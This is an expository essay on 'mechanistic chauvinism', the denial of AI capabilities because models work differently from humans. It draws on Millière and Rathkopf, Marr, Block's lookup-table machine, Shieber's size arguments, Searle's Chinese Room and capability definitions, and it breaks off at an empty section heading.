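# Mechanistic chauvinism: denying AI capabilities because they work differently from human ones

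## What mechanistic chauvinism is, and the opposite error

Mechanistic chauvinism means denying that an AI system has a capability because it does the task differently from people, however well it performs. A capability here is something a system can reliably do across a stated range of tasks, not just on one test. A system's mechanism is the set of internal parts and operations that cause its behaviour. Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The argument is about what they can do, and it leaves open whether they are conscious or have moral status.

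Addition is a simple example of the problem because nobody disputes what a right answer is. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced how three mid-sized language models add. The models represent each number as a position on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and add two numbers by manipulating those positions. No person adds like this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a slightly more familiar method in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path of computation estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model instead describes carrying the one.

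Suppose two evaluators disagree about whether these models can add. The first, a mechanistic chauvinist, says they can't, because adding means lining up columns and carrying, and nothing of that sort happens inside them. The second says they can, because their answers are right. The second evaluator may well be right about these models but is using a bad method called behaviour-only attribution, which means crediting a capability from test performance without asking what produced it. Any test contains a limited number of sums, so a system that had stored exactly those sums with their answers would get full marks and then fail on a new one.

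Behaviour-only attribution overlaps with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a non-human system without sufficient evidence, but either can occur without the other. Someone can credit a program with addition because it gave twenty right answers, without imagining that it resembles a person. Few people defend behaviour-only attribution as a general policy. The closest position in recent philosophy may be that of Cappelen and Dever, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarises. They hold that our everyday practice of recognising that someone has answered a question is reliable, so we may apply it to language models as we do to people, and ascribe the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes, without evidence about mechanism. Their thesis is more about mental states than test scores. Millière and Buckner treat success on a test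 as defeasible evidence at best, since a model may have met the test items in training or may exploit surface patterns that happen to go with the right answers.

### The definition and the lookup table

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define mechanistic chauvinism as the tendency to assume that when a model matches or exceeds average human performance, any substantive difference from human strategies is evidence that the model's solution lacks generality. They summarize it with the slogan "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds." The paper appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. In a preprint, *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) called it "Type-II anthropocentrism".

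Mechanistic chauvinism is a kind of anthropocentric bias, which means judging a non-human system by human standards without a justification for using them. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the study of language models presumably has to begin by comparing them with people, the only undisputed case of thinking with language. They want researchers to use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, but object to treating those abilities as requirements that models must meet.

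The preprint argues that we should instead judge competence by whether the system has learned a robust strategy that generalises. In its example, a model that relies on a giant lookup table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot apply what it has stored to new cases. A network that has learned a general algorithm for addition could be competent, even if no human would recognise the algorithm.

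A little arithmetic shows how much work the contrast does. A table covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries. Extend it to 999 and it needs a million, and each further digit multiplies the size by a hundred. However large it grows, there is a sum just past its edge. The school method needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it runs until the paper or the patience gives out. (Ned Block's imaginary machine Blockhead, which converses by searching a store of all possible exchanges, is the table stretched to cover conversation.)

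The table and the helix both differ from the school method, so the objection "it works differently from us" applies to both. But the table's flaw is that it has no answers beyond the sums it stores. People memorise sums too, as children do with single-digit addition. Whether the helix method also has a limit, and where, can be found by examining the method and trying it on harder sums, since its strangeness isn't evidence either way.

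### Competence, performance and the anxious student

This rests on a distinction between competence and performance in linguistics and cognitive science, which goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Competence usually means the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance means the behaviour we observe. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the gap with one student who lacks the competence but does well on a test by cheating, and another who knows the material but panics and does badly.

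A critic will object to applying this distinction to a language model because "knowledge" is a human notion, so the question assumes its answer. Millière and Rathkopf therefore restate the distinction without the word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard "under fair testing conditions". The preprint had said "ideal conditions", but conditions could be ideal for a model by luck, as when the correct answers on a test happen to be very common words that the model tends to produce anyway. The newer wording excludes such cases.

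A drawback of the restatement is that an evaluator needs some idea of what belongs to the core competence before calling a test fair. Fair conditions, as they explain them, are those in which the mechanisms for that competence can run without interference from anything else. Two people who disagree about what adding involves may therefore also disagree about which test of adding is fair. The definition gives them common terms for discussing the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

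Millière and Rathkopf also say that when researchers study people, they infer competence from success and incompetence from failure, but when they study language models, they make only the second inference. "Only" seems too strong, since their own paper discusses work by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who took good scores on novel analogy problems as a sign that analogical reasoning had emerged in these models. But an evaluator who counts every failure and explains away every success is biased, and distinguishing performance from competence helps to expose that bias. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the distinction in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* to guard against both reading human traits into a model too easily and dismissing a capacity because the model does not achieve it in a recognisably human way.

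### When the failure comes from somewhere else

Mechanistic chauvinism is one of two biases in Millière and Rathkopf's taxonomy. The other, auxiliary oversight, is the tendency to overlook the possibility that a model failed because of an auxiliary factor, which is anything outside the competence under test that lowers performance, such as a student's nerves during an exam. An evaluator can easily misread a model's wrong answers in this way without discounting its right ones, as mechanistic chauvinists do, and vice versa.

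In language models, the auxiliary factor is sometimes an extra demand in the test. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Hu and Frank on whether models track grammar. A researcher can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two strings. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because judging a sentence is a separate skill from being sensitive to its grammar.

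Sometimes a model fails because it can't do enough computation before answering. A person who cannot multiply two large numbers mentally may manage it with pen and paper, and many models do much better when they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf ran a small demonstration on an experimental model that refines its internal state over a variable number of rounds before it answers. In the test sentence, someone putting glow sticks into mason jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars". With more rounds, and no other change to the model or the problem, it settled on the correct answer, "glow sticks".

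The most debatable kind is interference inside the model. A network may contain a circuit that carries out a general algorithm, alongside memorised answers or a cruder rule that pushes the output towards errors. Millière and Rathkopf prefer to call this a competent system with an impediment rather than a system with a fragile competence, because researchers can isolate the good circuit from the process that disturbs it. That seems right about competence as they define it, but competence in that sense does not give the system the capability. If the cruder rule keeps overriding the circuit, the system gets its sums wrong, and the sound circuit doesn't help anyone who relies on the answers.

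### Three levels of description

"It works differently" can mean several things, and a framework from vision research helps to sort them. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that we have to understand any information-processing device at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules of addition match what we expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing (a + 0 = a), the order of the goods makes no difference (a + b = b + a), paying for them in two piles leaves the total unchanged ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)), and returning an item cancels its price (a + (−a) = 0). The next level, representation and algorithm, covers how the device does the computation. The register might hold numbers as ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost digits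 and carry. The bottom level is the physical device. Marr pointed out that a child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register, though one has a brain and the other has wires and transistors.

Complaints about a machine that adds can concern what it computes, the algorithm it uses, or the material it is made of. "It has only memorised the sums" is a complaint about what the machine computes, though it sounds like one about method, because the machine's function matches addition on the stored pairs but not elsewhere. Someone who says "It does not carry" accepts that the machine computes addition but objects to the algorithm. Someone who says "It is made of silicon" objects to the material.

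Millière and Rathkopf place the dispute at the levels of computation and algorithm, and set aside what a system is made of. If a competence is defined as requiring a biological substrate, no silicon system can have it, and they write in their preprint that this impossibility is logical rather than empirical. Material can still make a real difference to what a system does. Marr noted that wiring is easy to add in brains and hard to add in conventional computers, which favours different algorithms in each. But such a difference will show up in the algorithm or the answers, where researchers can look for it.

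The popular dismissal of language models as "just next-token predictors" (a token is a word or piece of a word) fits none of the levels very well. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that such claims need further justification. Millière and Buckner call the inference a fallacy. Predicting the next token is the objective that shaped the model in its main phase of training. Knowing that objective is not enough to know which algorithms the model acquired in meeting it, just as knowing that natural selection shaped the eye is not enough to know how the eye works.

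### Evidence or definition?

Millière and Rathkopf accuse people of slightly different things in their definition and their slogan. The definition describes people who treat a difference in strategy as evidence that a model's success will not generalise (the evidential reading), while the slogan describes people who treat the human way of doing something as part of what that thing is (the definitional reading). Much of the later argument depends on which reading is meant.

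On the evidential reading, the chauvinist predicts that the helix models will go wrong on longer numbers or unfamiliar formats because their method is alien, even though they get these sums right. This suspicion is reasonable. Marr observed that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. In his own research, experiments on human vision persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from two eyes, although their account of what the brain had to compute stayed the same. A teacher who knows that a child adds by carrying will look for forgotten carries. With an unfamiliar method, nobody knows yet where to look for errors, which is a good reason to test more widely before trusting it.

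A difference in method is a poor reason to decide the result before testing. A method unlike ours may fail sooner than ours, later, or only on cases we never encounter. The evidential chauvinist is wrong to treat *any* substantive difference as a sign that an ability is narrow, and makes a more serious mistake by still calling it narrow after the system has handled longer numbers and unfamiliar formats.

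On the definitional reading, the claim makes no testable prediction. If carrying is part of what "adding" means, the helix models do not add, however many sums they get right. Millière and Rathkopf find this move in the dispute over syntax, where some linguists tie competence to an architecture they hypothesise in humans, which makes language models "incompetent by fiat". The move often rests on the inference that because humans do something a certain way, it can only be done that way. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn against confusing sufficient mechanisms with necessary ones. They argue that feedback mechanisms, contrary to earlier suggestions, might not be necessary for the visual reasoning tasks they examined.

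Still, a definition of this kind is sometimes legitimate, because some words do name a procedure. Someone who divides 84 by 4 by halving it twice gets the right answer, 21, without doing long division. It isn't prejudiced to point that out, but it is no evidence about whether to trust the answer. The mistake is to argue by definition that a system isn't *really* adding, and then conclude that we shouldn't rely on its sums. Only the evidential claim could support that conclusion.

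A difference in mechanism can also be a strong reason not to use a model for some other purpose, such as learning how people process language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of the debate over what language models can teach linguists, discusses a thought experiment from a critic, Resnik. Aliens arrive, learn to produce language by reading every text ever written, and let us probe their brains. We would have no obvious reason to expect anything there to correspond to the human apparatus. If nothing did, the aliens would be bad guides to how people process language, but they would still be able to produce it.

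To tell which reading a sceptic has in mind, Gilestro proposes in *The Mimicry Trap* asking what evidence would change the sceptic's verdict. The sceptic has to answer before the results are in, and the answer has to describe a test that someone could run and that would count equally for a human or an animal. For example, a sceptic who would be persuaded by correct sums of twenty-digit numbers, from a model that was not trained on such sums, holds the evidential view and may turn out to be right. Gilestro accepts that a single objection from mechanism can be sound, and reserves the diagnosis for people who raise such objections wholesale or whose conclusion no result could change. Enthusiasts should answer a similar question: someone who credits a model with addition because its answers are right should be able to say which wrong answers would change their mind.

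## Thought experiments about the same behaviour from different mechanisms

The worry that a machine might think in an unfamiliar way dates back to Turing (1950). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. He asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Philosophers now mostly discuss a simpler version, the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

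Turing saw that the imitation game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, he wrote, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might do something that should count as thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and lose the game for that reason. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that "we need not be troubled" by it if someone builds a machine that plays the game well.

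This answer treats success in the game as enough for credit and failure as inconclusive. A machine that thinks in an alien way can still get credit, but only if it hides whatever is alien in its answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is a hundred too low. A machine that instantly gave the right sum would reveal that it was a machine. Treating success as enough also assumes that nothing could play well without thinking, an assumption later philosophers attacked.

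### Chauvinism and liberalism

The word "chauvinism" entered this debate through Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which compared theories of mental states such as pain and desire. Behaviourism identifies a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways in certain situations. Its critics say that it ascribes mental properties to things that do not have them, a fault Block called *liberalism*. Physicalism, as he used the word, identifies pain with a physical state, such as a brain state. He called its fault *chauvinism*, because it denies mental properties to systems that do have them, including "those poor brainless creatures who nonetheless have minds".

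Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. They hoped this definition would exclude systems without minds while including all genuine minds. Block argued that tying the theory more closely to scientific psychology can exclude the mindless systems, but that any version strict enough to do so also excludes some genuine minds.

Attributing capabilities on behaviour alone is a form of what Block called liberalism, and mechanistic chauvinism is named after the opposite fault, but his terms apply only loosely here. Block was asking which systems have minds, a broader question than which systems can add. The chauvinism he described also concerns what a system is made of, whereas mechanistic chauvinism concerns how it works.

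### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) makes the best-known case against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not how intelligent one person is compared with another.

Block revised the Turing test before arguing against it, because he thought human judges could be too easily fooled or too strict. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, so that any remark containing "father" could bring up a stock question about the speaker's father. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Another judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style. Block therefore removed the judge and stated the view he wanted to refute in its strongest form, that intelligence is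 the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He chose the word "capacity" because an intelligent person who is paralysed or playing dumb still has it.

To build Block's machine, a large and clever team goes through every sequence of sentences that people could type within an hour. The number of sequences is enormous but finite, because only finitely many strings of letters can be typed in that time. The team keeps each sequence that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team members imagine a particular person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. They record these conversations on tape.

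Using the list takes no cleverness. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation, B. After the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. The team will have stored suitable nonsense for a judge who opens by asking for it. A tidier version stores the conversations as a tree, in which each thing the judge might say leads to one prepared reply, and that reply branches to each thing the judge might say next.

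No judge can expose the machine within the hour, because the team has already prepared a reply to everything the judge could type. The machine has the capacity that was supposed to amount to intelligence, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

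Block denies that his machine thinks, but not that it can keep up a conversation. It has a reply to anything said within the hour, and a bigger store would cover a longer test. The usual complaint about a table of memorised sums is different, namely that it can't answer a sum it doesn't contain. Pruss (2024) separates thinking from capability more sharply with a chess example. A machine that stores the best move for each of about 10⁴⁰ legal positions does not, Pruss says, think about playing chess. It would also never play a bad move, so it would be a strong opponent. Whether it "can play chess" depends on how far a capability claim is also a claim about method.

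### Why the objection is not chauvinist

Block expected to be called a chauvinist and answered with a story about Martians who behave just like us. We learn their languages, trade with them and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then find that the underlying mechanisms are very different, as if two teams of engineers had made different design choices throughout. One team might build a machine that draws inferences directly from English sentences, while the other builds one that first translates each sentence into a logical notation, which takes more effort but simplifies the rules of inference. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide on these grounds that the Martians are not intelligent. This is consistent with his own view, because he can believe that one kind of processing never produces intelligence without believing that only one kind can.

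He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. He is explicit that the "mere fact" that its processing differs from ours does not count against it. Nor does it matter that people wrote its lines. A machine with the same contents that came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

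Block also describes Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board, so that the grandmasters are playing each other. We stop admiring his chess as soon as we learn how he does it, and we don't need a new definition of intelligence to do so.

The weak point is "richness", which Block admits he can't say much about. He compares himself to someone who refutes a definition of life by showing that it would make paper clips alive, but who has no better definition. That is a fair way to refute a definition, but it gives an evaluator only one clear case of poor processing, without a rule for judging others. In a footnote about another imaginary device, Block says we may regard the device as unintelligent because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among our mental states. That sounds much more like a demand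 for human resemblance, which is in tension with what he says about the Martians.

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its internal processes. McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, treats the table as an optimised version of a computational model of a person. He argues that we should grant the optimised version whatever mental states we would grant the model, so we cannot dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table program is intelligent. But it is hard to see why the table should inherit the model's mental states. A printed book of solutions does not think just because its author did, and if a model works out every answer in advance, the thinking also happens in advance.

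### How big the table would have to be

Suppose there are only ten sensible ways to continue a conversation at each step. Two steps then give a hundred possible conversations, and a hundred steps give 10¹⁰⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that stored each conversation in a single atom would run out of atoms at around the eightieth step.

Ten is also far too low. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, which he admits is an arbitrary guess. If an hour's test takes a hundred sentences, there would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

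None of this troubled Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could build it. He is right about the logic. But the table's size matters a great deal to someone assessing an actual system, who wants to know whether that system could be a lookup table.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long the largest possible lookup table could sustain a conversation. A conversation that carries *n* bits of information is one of 2ⁿ possibilities, and a pure table needs an entry for each, so a store of *S* bits lasts for only about log₂ *S* bits of conversation. Shieber imagined packing the accessible universe with one bit in every cell about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and rounded the result up to 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is enough for about 670 bits of conversation. English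 carries roughly one bit per character, so the table would run out after about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. Doubling the store would add about one character. Even if this estimate of the store were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would last for about 800 words, or less than five minutes.

Shieber later lowered this figure in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). Allowing for the time signals need to cross such a large store cuts the longest possible test to about 27 seconds. A stricter physical limit, based on the store's surface area rather than its volume, cuts it to about 18 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre could handle a test of less than six seconds.

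The size of the universe doesn't by itself rule out a table of stored answers, because a judge asks only a few of the possible questions, and a small table could hold the answers to those. Shieber therefore adds an argument from sampling. Suppose a system can cope with fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning. The judge picks *k* of them at random and passes the system only if it copes with more than three-quarters. The chance of a lucky pass is then below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred lines of questioning and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. The questions must be random and unknown to the builders beforehand. If the judge keeps to topics the builders have prepared, the transcript will look just as impressive but won't show that the system can cope with other questions.

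A real system that passes a long test with unpredictable questions therefore cannot be a pure table. Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable and that a test of intelligence must rule out this kind of mechanism. But he thinks behaviour can rule it out, given very weak assumptions about physics. I find this the most useful result in the exchange, since it means that someone who cares about mechanism can still learn a good deal about it from behaviour.

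The result depends on the test being long and open-ended. Chess has few enough positions that there are enough atoms to build Pruss's table, and the same is true of any fixed exam. A limit on storage also can't rule out shallow programs that aren't tables. ELIZA, for example, stores almost nothing, because it applies one rule about "father" to every sentence that contains the word.

Block suggested a hybrid program that combines a modest number of conversation trees with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott objects that the argument depends on an exhaustive table, not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". The objection seems fair, since nobody has shown that any such program would pass a long, searching test, or that one good enough to pass would still be just a bag of tricks.

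Language models fall in this middle ground. Millière and Buckner note that they memorise some of their training text word for word. But they also produce text that was not in it, and their capacity to memorise is limited, so they are not literal Blockheads. A more careful sceptic says they interpolate between memorised examples, and so do well on cases close to their training and badly on cases far from it. Settling that dispute requires altered tests and studies of what the models compute, rather than a count of atoms.

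As a simpler safeguard, Pruss proposes limiting the machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of a person's. Turing expected about 10⁹ bits of storage to be enough for the imitation game. A small memory is good evidence that a machine isn't reciting, but a large memory is poor evidence that it is, because the machine may use the space for something else. An evaluator who failed a machine on memory size alone would be treating a human-sized memory as a requirement.

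### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) went further than Block in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program can answer that he did not eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't include this detail.

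Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and others get so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand any Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he argues that running a program is never enough for understanding.

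The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argues, and he still would not understand Chinese.

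A defender can reply that the man now has two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds them nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He says the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

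He is right that his opponents cannot simply assume this. But he also needs an argument for his own inference that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him does. Someone can do long division by following the rules by rote, without knowing that they are dividing. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like division in this respect, and moving the rulebook into the man's head doesn't settle it. Block thinks that some systems in which little agents shuffle symbols would be intelligent.

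Searle is not a mechanistic chauvinist, though he is easily mistaken for one. He allows that Martians with brains made of different stuff might understand things, and compares this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than chlorophyll's. He also thinks a program that used the human method would still not understand. When critics suggest simulating every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, he imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and argues that this system wouldn't understand Chinese either. He thinks understanding requires physical causes with the same powers as the brain's, and that no program can supply those by itself.

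Searle also doesn't dispute the performance. He stipulates that the room answers questions about a Chinese story as well as a native speaker would, so it is a misuse of the example to cite it as a reason to expect a language model to misread a contract. Gilestro treats it as a warning sign when a critic accepts a system's outputs but says that some unobservable quality is missing. Searle could answer that the quality is not hidden in his example, since the man in the room can tell that he understands English and not Chinese. That answer is harder to give for a computer, which has no man inside to ask.

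### From imagined machines to real ones

If Block's machine is possible and does not think, then the right behaviour does not guarantee thought, and an evaluator who never asks about mechanism could, in principle, be wrong about a system that passes every test. But Block and Searle knew how their systems worked because they had made them up. Nobody can stipulate how a trained model works, and the fact that a table or a rulebook *could* have produced its answers is no evidence that one did. Someone who suspects that a chess program is another Jones has a good reason to look for the second board, but no reason to withdraw credit for the games until they find it.

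## What a capability claim says about mechanism

Some definitions of capability imply almost nothing about method, so Pruss's machine would count as able to play chess under them, but others imply a great deal.

Many philosophers have analysed "she can do it" as "she would do it if she tried". Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* adapts this analysis to models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try". "Trying" is their shorthand for a condition that an evaluator can check, and it doesn't assume that the model has a will.

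Harding and Sharadin explain why the condition is needed with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single verdict doesn't settle whether he can, because he could be right by guessing or wrong because the light was bad. They think most people who evaluate models therefore use the simple rule that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt.

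This rule is too permissive. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. A model can succeed by coincidence too. If a user tells it to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, it will give the right answer, but only because it is following the instruction.

The condition about trying excludes such cases. A model is trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. To check this, an evaluator tests whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. If the question is "What is 23 + 34?", a model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The obedient model still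 says 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its correct answer to the original question earns no credit. A model that tries to find the sum but gets it wrong does meet the condition, and the error counts against it.

### How mechanism gets back in

This account doesn't require a human method. Harding and Sharadin allow that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase, or if he had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer on all vases. An auctioneer who only shows him familiar vases could sensibly employ him as he is, though his ability wouldn't extend beyond that job. His success is a coincidence only if what he is really doing and what we credit him with doing would give different verdicts in some possible case.

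To find such a case, an evaluator has to guess what else Kevin might be doing. An evaluator who suspects that he sorts by condition will show him a battered Ming and a pristine forgery. Without that suspicion, the evaluator could show him a thousand more of the usual vases and conclude that he is an expert. A hypothesis about mechanism therefore guides the choice of test, even when the test measures only behaviour.

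The same problem can arise with prompts. Suppose whoever writes the prompts includes the answer to each sum. If a model copies that answer, its output will change when the numbers change and stay the same when the problem is reworded, just as it would if the model were adding. Only an evaluator who suspects copying will think to test for it by putting a wrong answer in the prompt.

Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural tests cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and that behavioural evidence always leaves more than one explanation open. They say an evaluator may sometimes have to look inside the model and intervene on its internal states. The mechanism is then evidence about what the model is doing, and the human mechanism has no special standing.

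Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a simpler definition from machine learning, in which a capability is a measurable behaviour. A model has the capability if its performance, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline when either is changed slightly. Researchers can calculate this, but it is easier to pass with a trick than Harding and Sharadin's test. Kevin's trick still works after any minor change that leaves the battered vases battered, so by this definition he can detect forgeries.

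The definition from Balasubramanian and colleagues is stricter in another way, because it considers a model's average performance. Harding and Sharadin require success under only one favourable set of conditions, so they would say a model can add even if it adds perfectly with one kind of prompt and badly with all the others. Balasubramanian and colleagues might find that model's average too low and call its capability latent, meaning that the right prompt or intervention can bring it out.

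Although the researchers leave mechanism out of their definition of a capability, their main hypothesis is mechanistic. They propose that a capability corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal states. To test this, they compared a small model's internal states before and after extra training that improves its mathematics. They mapped the difference into a larger model that had not had this training and added it while that model worked. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by its version with the extra training. The researchers treat the internal direction as a possible cause of the capability, and they needed a separate, behavioural measure to tell whether they had found it.

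### Floridi's "agency without intelligence"

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, builds mechanism into the concept of intelligence. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT to summarise *The Divine Comedy* and judged the result better than a mediocre student's. He still denied that such models think, reason or understand, because they process text statistically, "working on the formal structure, and not on the meaning". Gilestro reconstructs the argument like this:

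1. Intelligence requires the processing of meanings.
2. Language models process only the formal structure of text, and not its meaning.
3. Therefore language models lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

Gilestro complains that no evidence could refute Floridi's argument. Anyone who accepts the two premises must accept the conclusion, and Floridi never says what a model would have to do to disprove the second. His 2023 paper also pointed to failures, such as ChatGPT's foolish answer when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Models have since overcome several of the weaknesses he listed, but according to Gilestro, Floridi kept the same verdict and based it on mechanism instead of performance.

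The complaint is only partly fair, because the premises of every valid argument settle its conclusion. Evidence has to bear on the premises, so a defender of Floridi needs independent support for the second one. A later paper, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), provides some. It compares two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult what others have written and can also observe the world directly, while a model has only what people have written and so relies on connections they have already made between words and things.

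This is a claim about where a model gets its information, and it could be false of some systems. A robot that checked its words against what it saw and touched would have its own access to the world. Gilestro offers to withdraw the charge if a defender supplies a criterion that some conceivable finding could satisfy, and access to the world seems a reasonable candidate. But Floridi's defenders would then have to say how much access is enough, since many leading models already take in images, sound and video. They would also have to show that a system with only secondhand access cannot be working on meaning at all, which is a much stronger claim.

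Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't show that there is any task a model can't do. Floridi says that we have decoupled "the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent", which concedes that models can act successfully. The 2025 paper has a formal test of success that doesn't mention mechanism. For a given question, let P_human be the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI the set that a reader would draw from the model's output. The output is sound when P_AI ⊆ P_human, that is, when every claim the reader would draw from it is one that the ideally informed person could also draw.

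Floridi and colleagues make one claim that bears directly on capability. They say that unsound outputs, or hallucinations, are intrinsic to the architecture of these models rather than faults that engineers could remove. This is a prediction about reliability and needs the same kind of support as any other prediction. Someone who cites "agency without intelligence" as a reason not to trust a model's summaries relies on it.

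### Human-like behaviour or human-like computation

Some capability terms imply more about mechanism than others. "Theory of mind" is the ability to keep track of what others believe and want. In the standard test for children, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, then another person moves it. A child who says the first person will look in the original place has understood that people can have false beliefs.

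Language models pass many written versions of this test and fail some altered ones, and researchers disagree about what these results show. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that much of the disagreement arises because it is unclear what the tests are for. Some researchers want to know whether a model behaves as people do, while others want to know whether it carries out the computations that produce that behaviour in people. Two researchers can therefore agree about every result and still disagree about whether the model has a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman add that many of the tests also measure things other than theory of mind.

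The name "theory of mind" seems to imply that a system represents what others believe. A system that stored the right answer to every test story would predict behaviour without having a theory of anyone's mind. But representing beliefs is a requirement about *what* the system computes, the top level in Marr's scheme, and leaves the algorithm open, so a model could meet it by a method that no human brain uses. Addition has no comparable requirement, because adding only involves representing numbers.

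An evaluator can avoid most of the trouble by reporting the narrower claim about behaviour, for example, that the model predicts where people with false beliefs will look in the kinds of story tested. This is usually what someone deploying the model wants to know, and it needs less evidence than the claim that the model has a theory of mind.

### What an exam pass relies on

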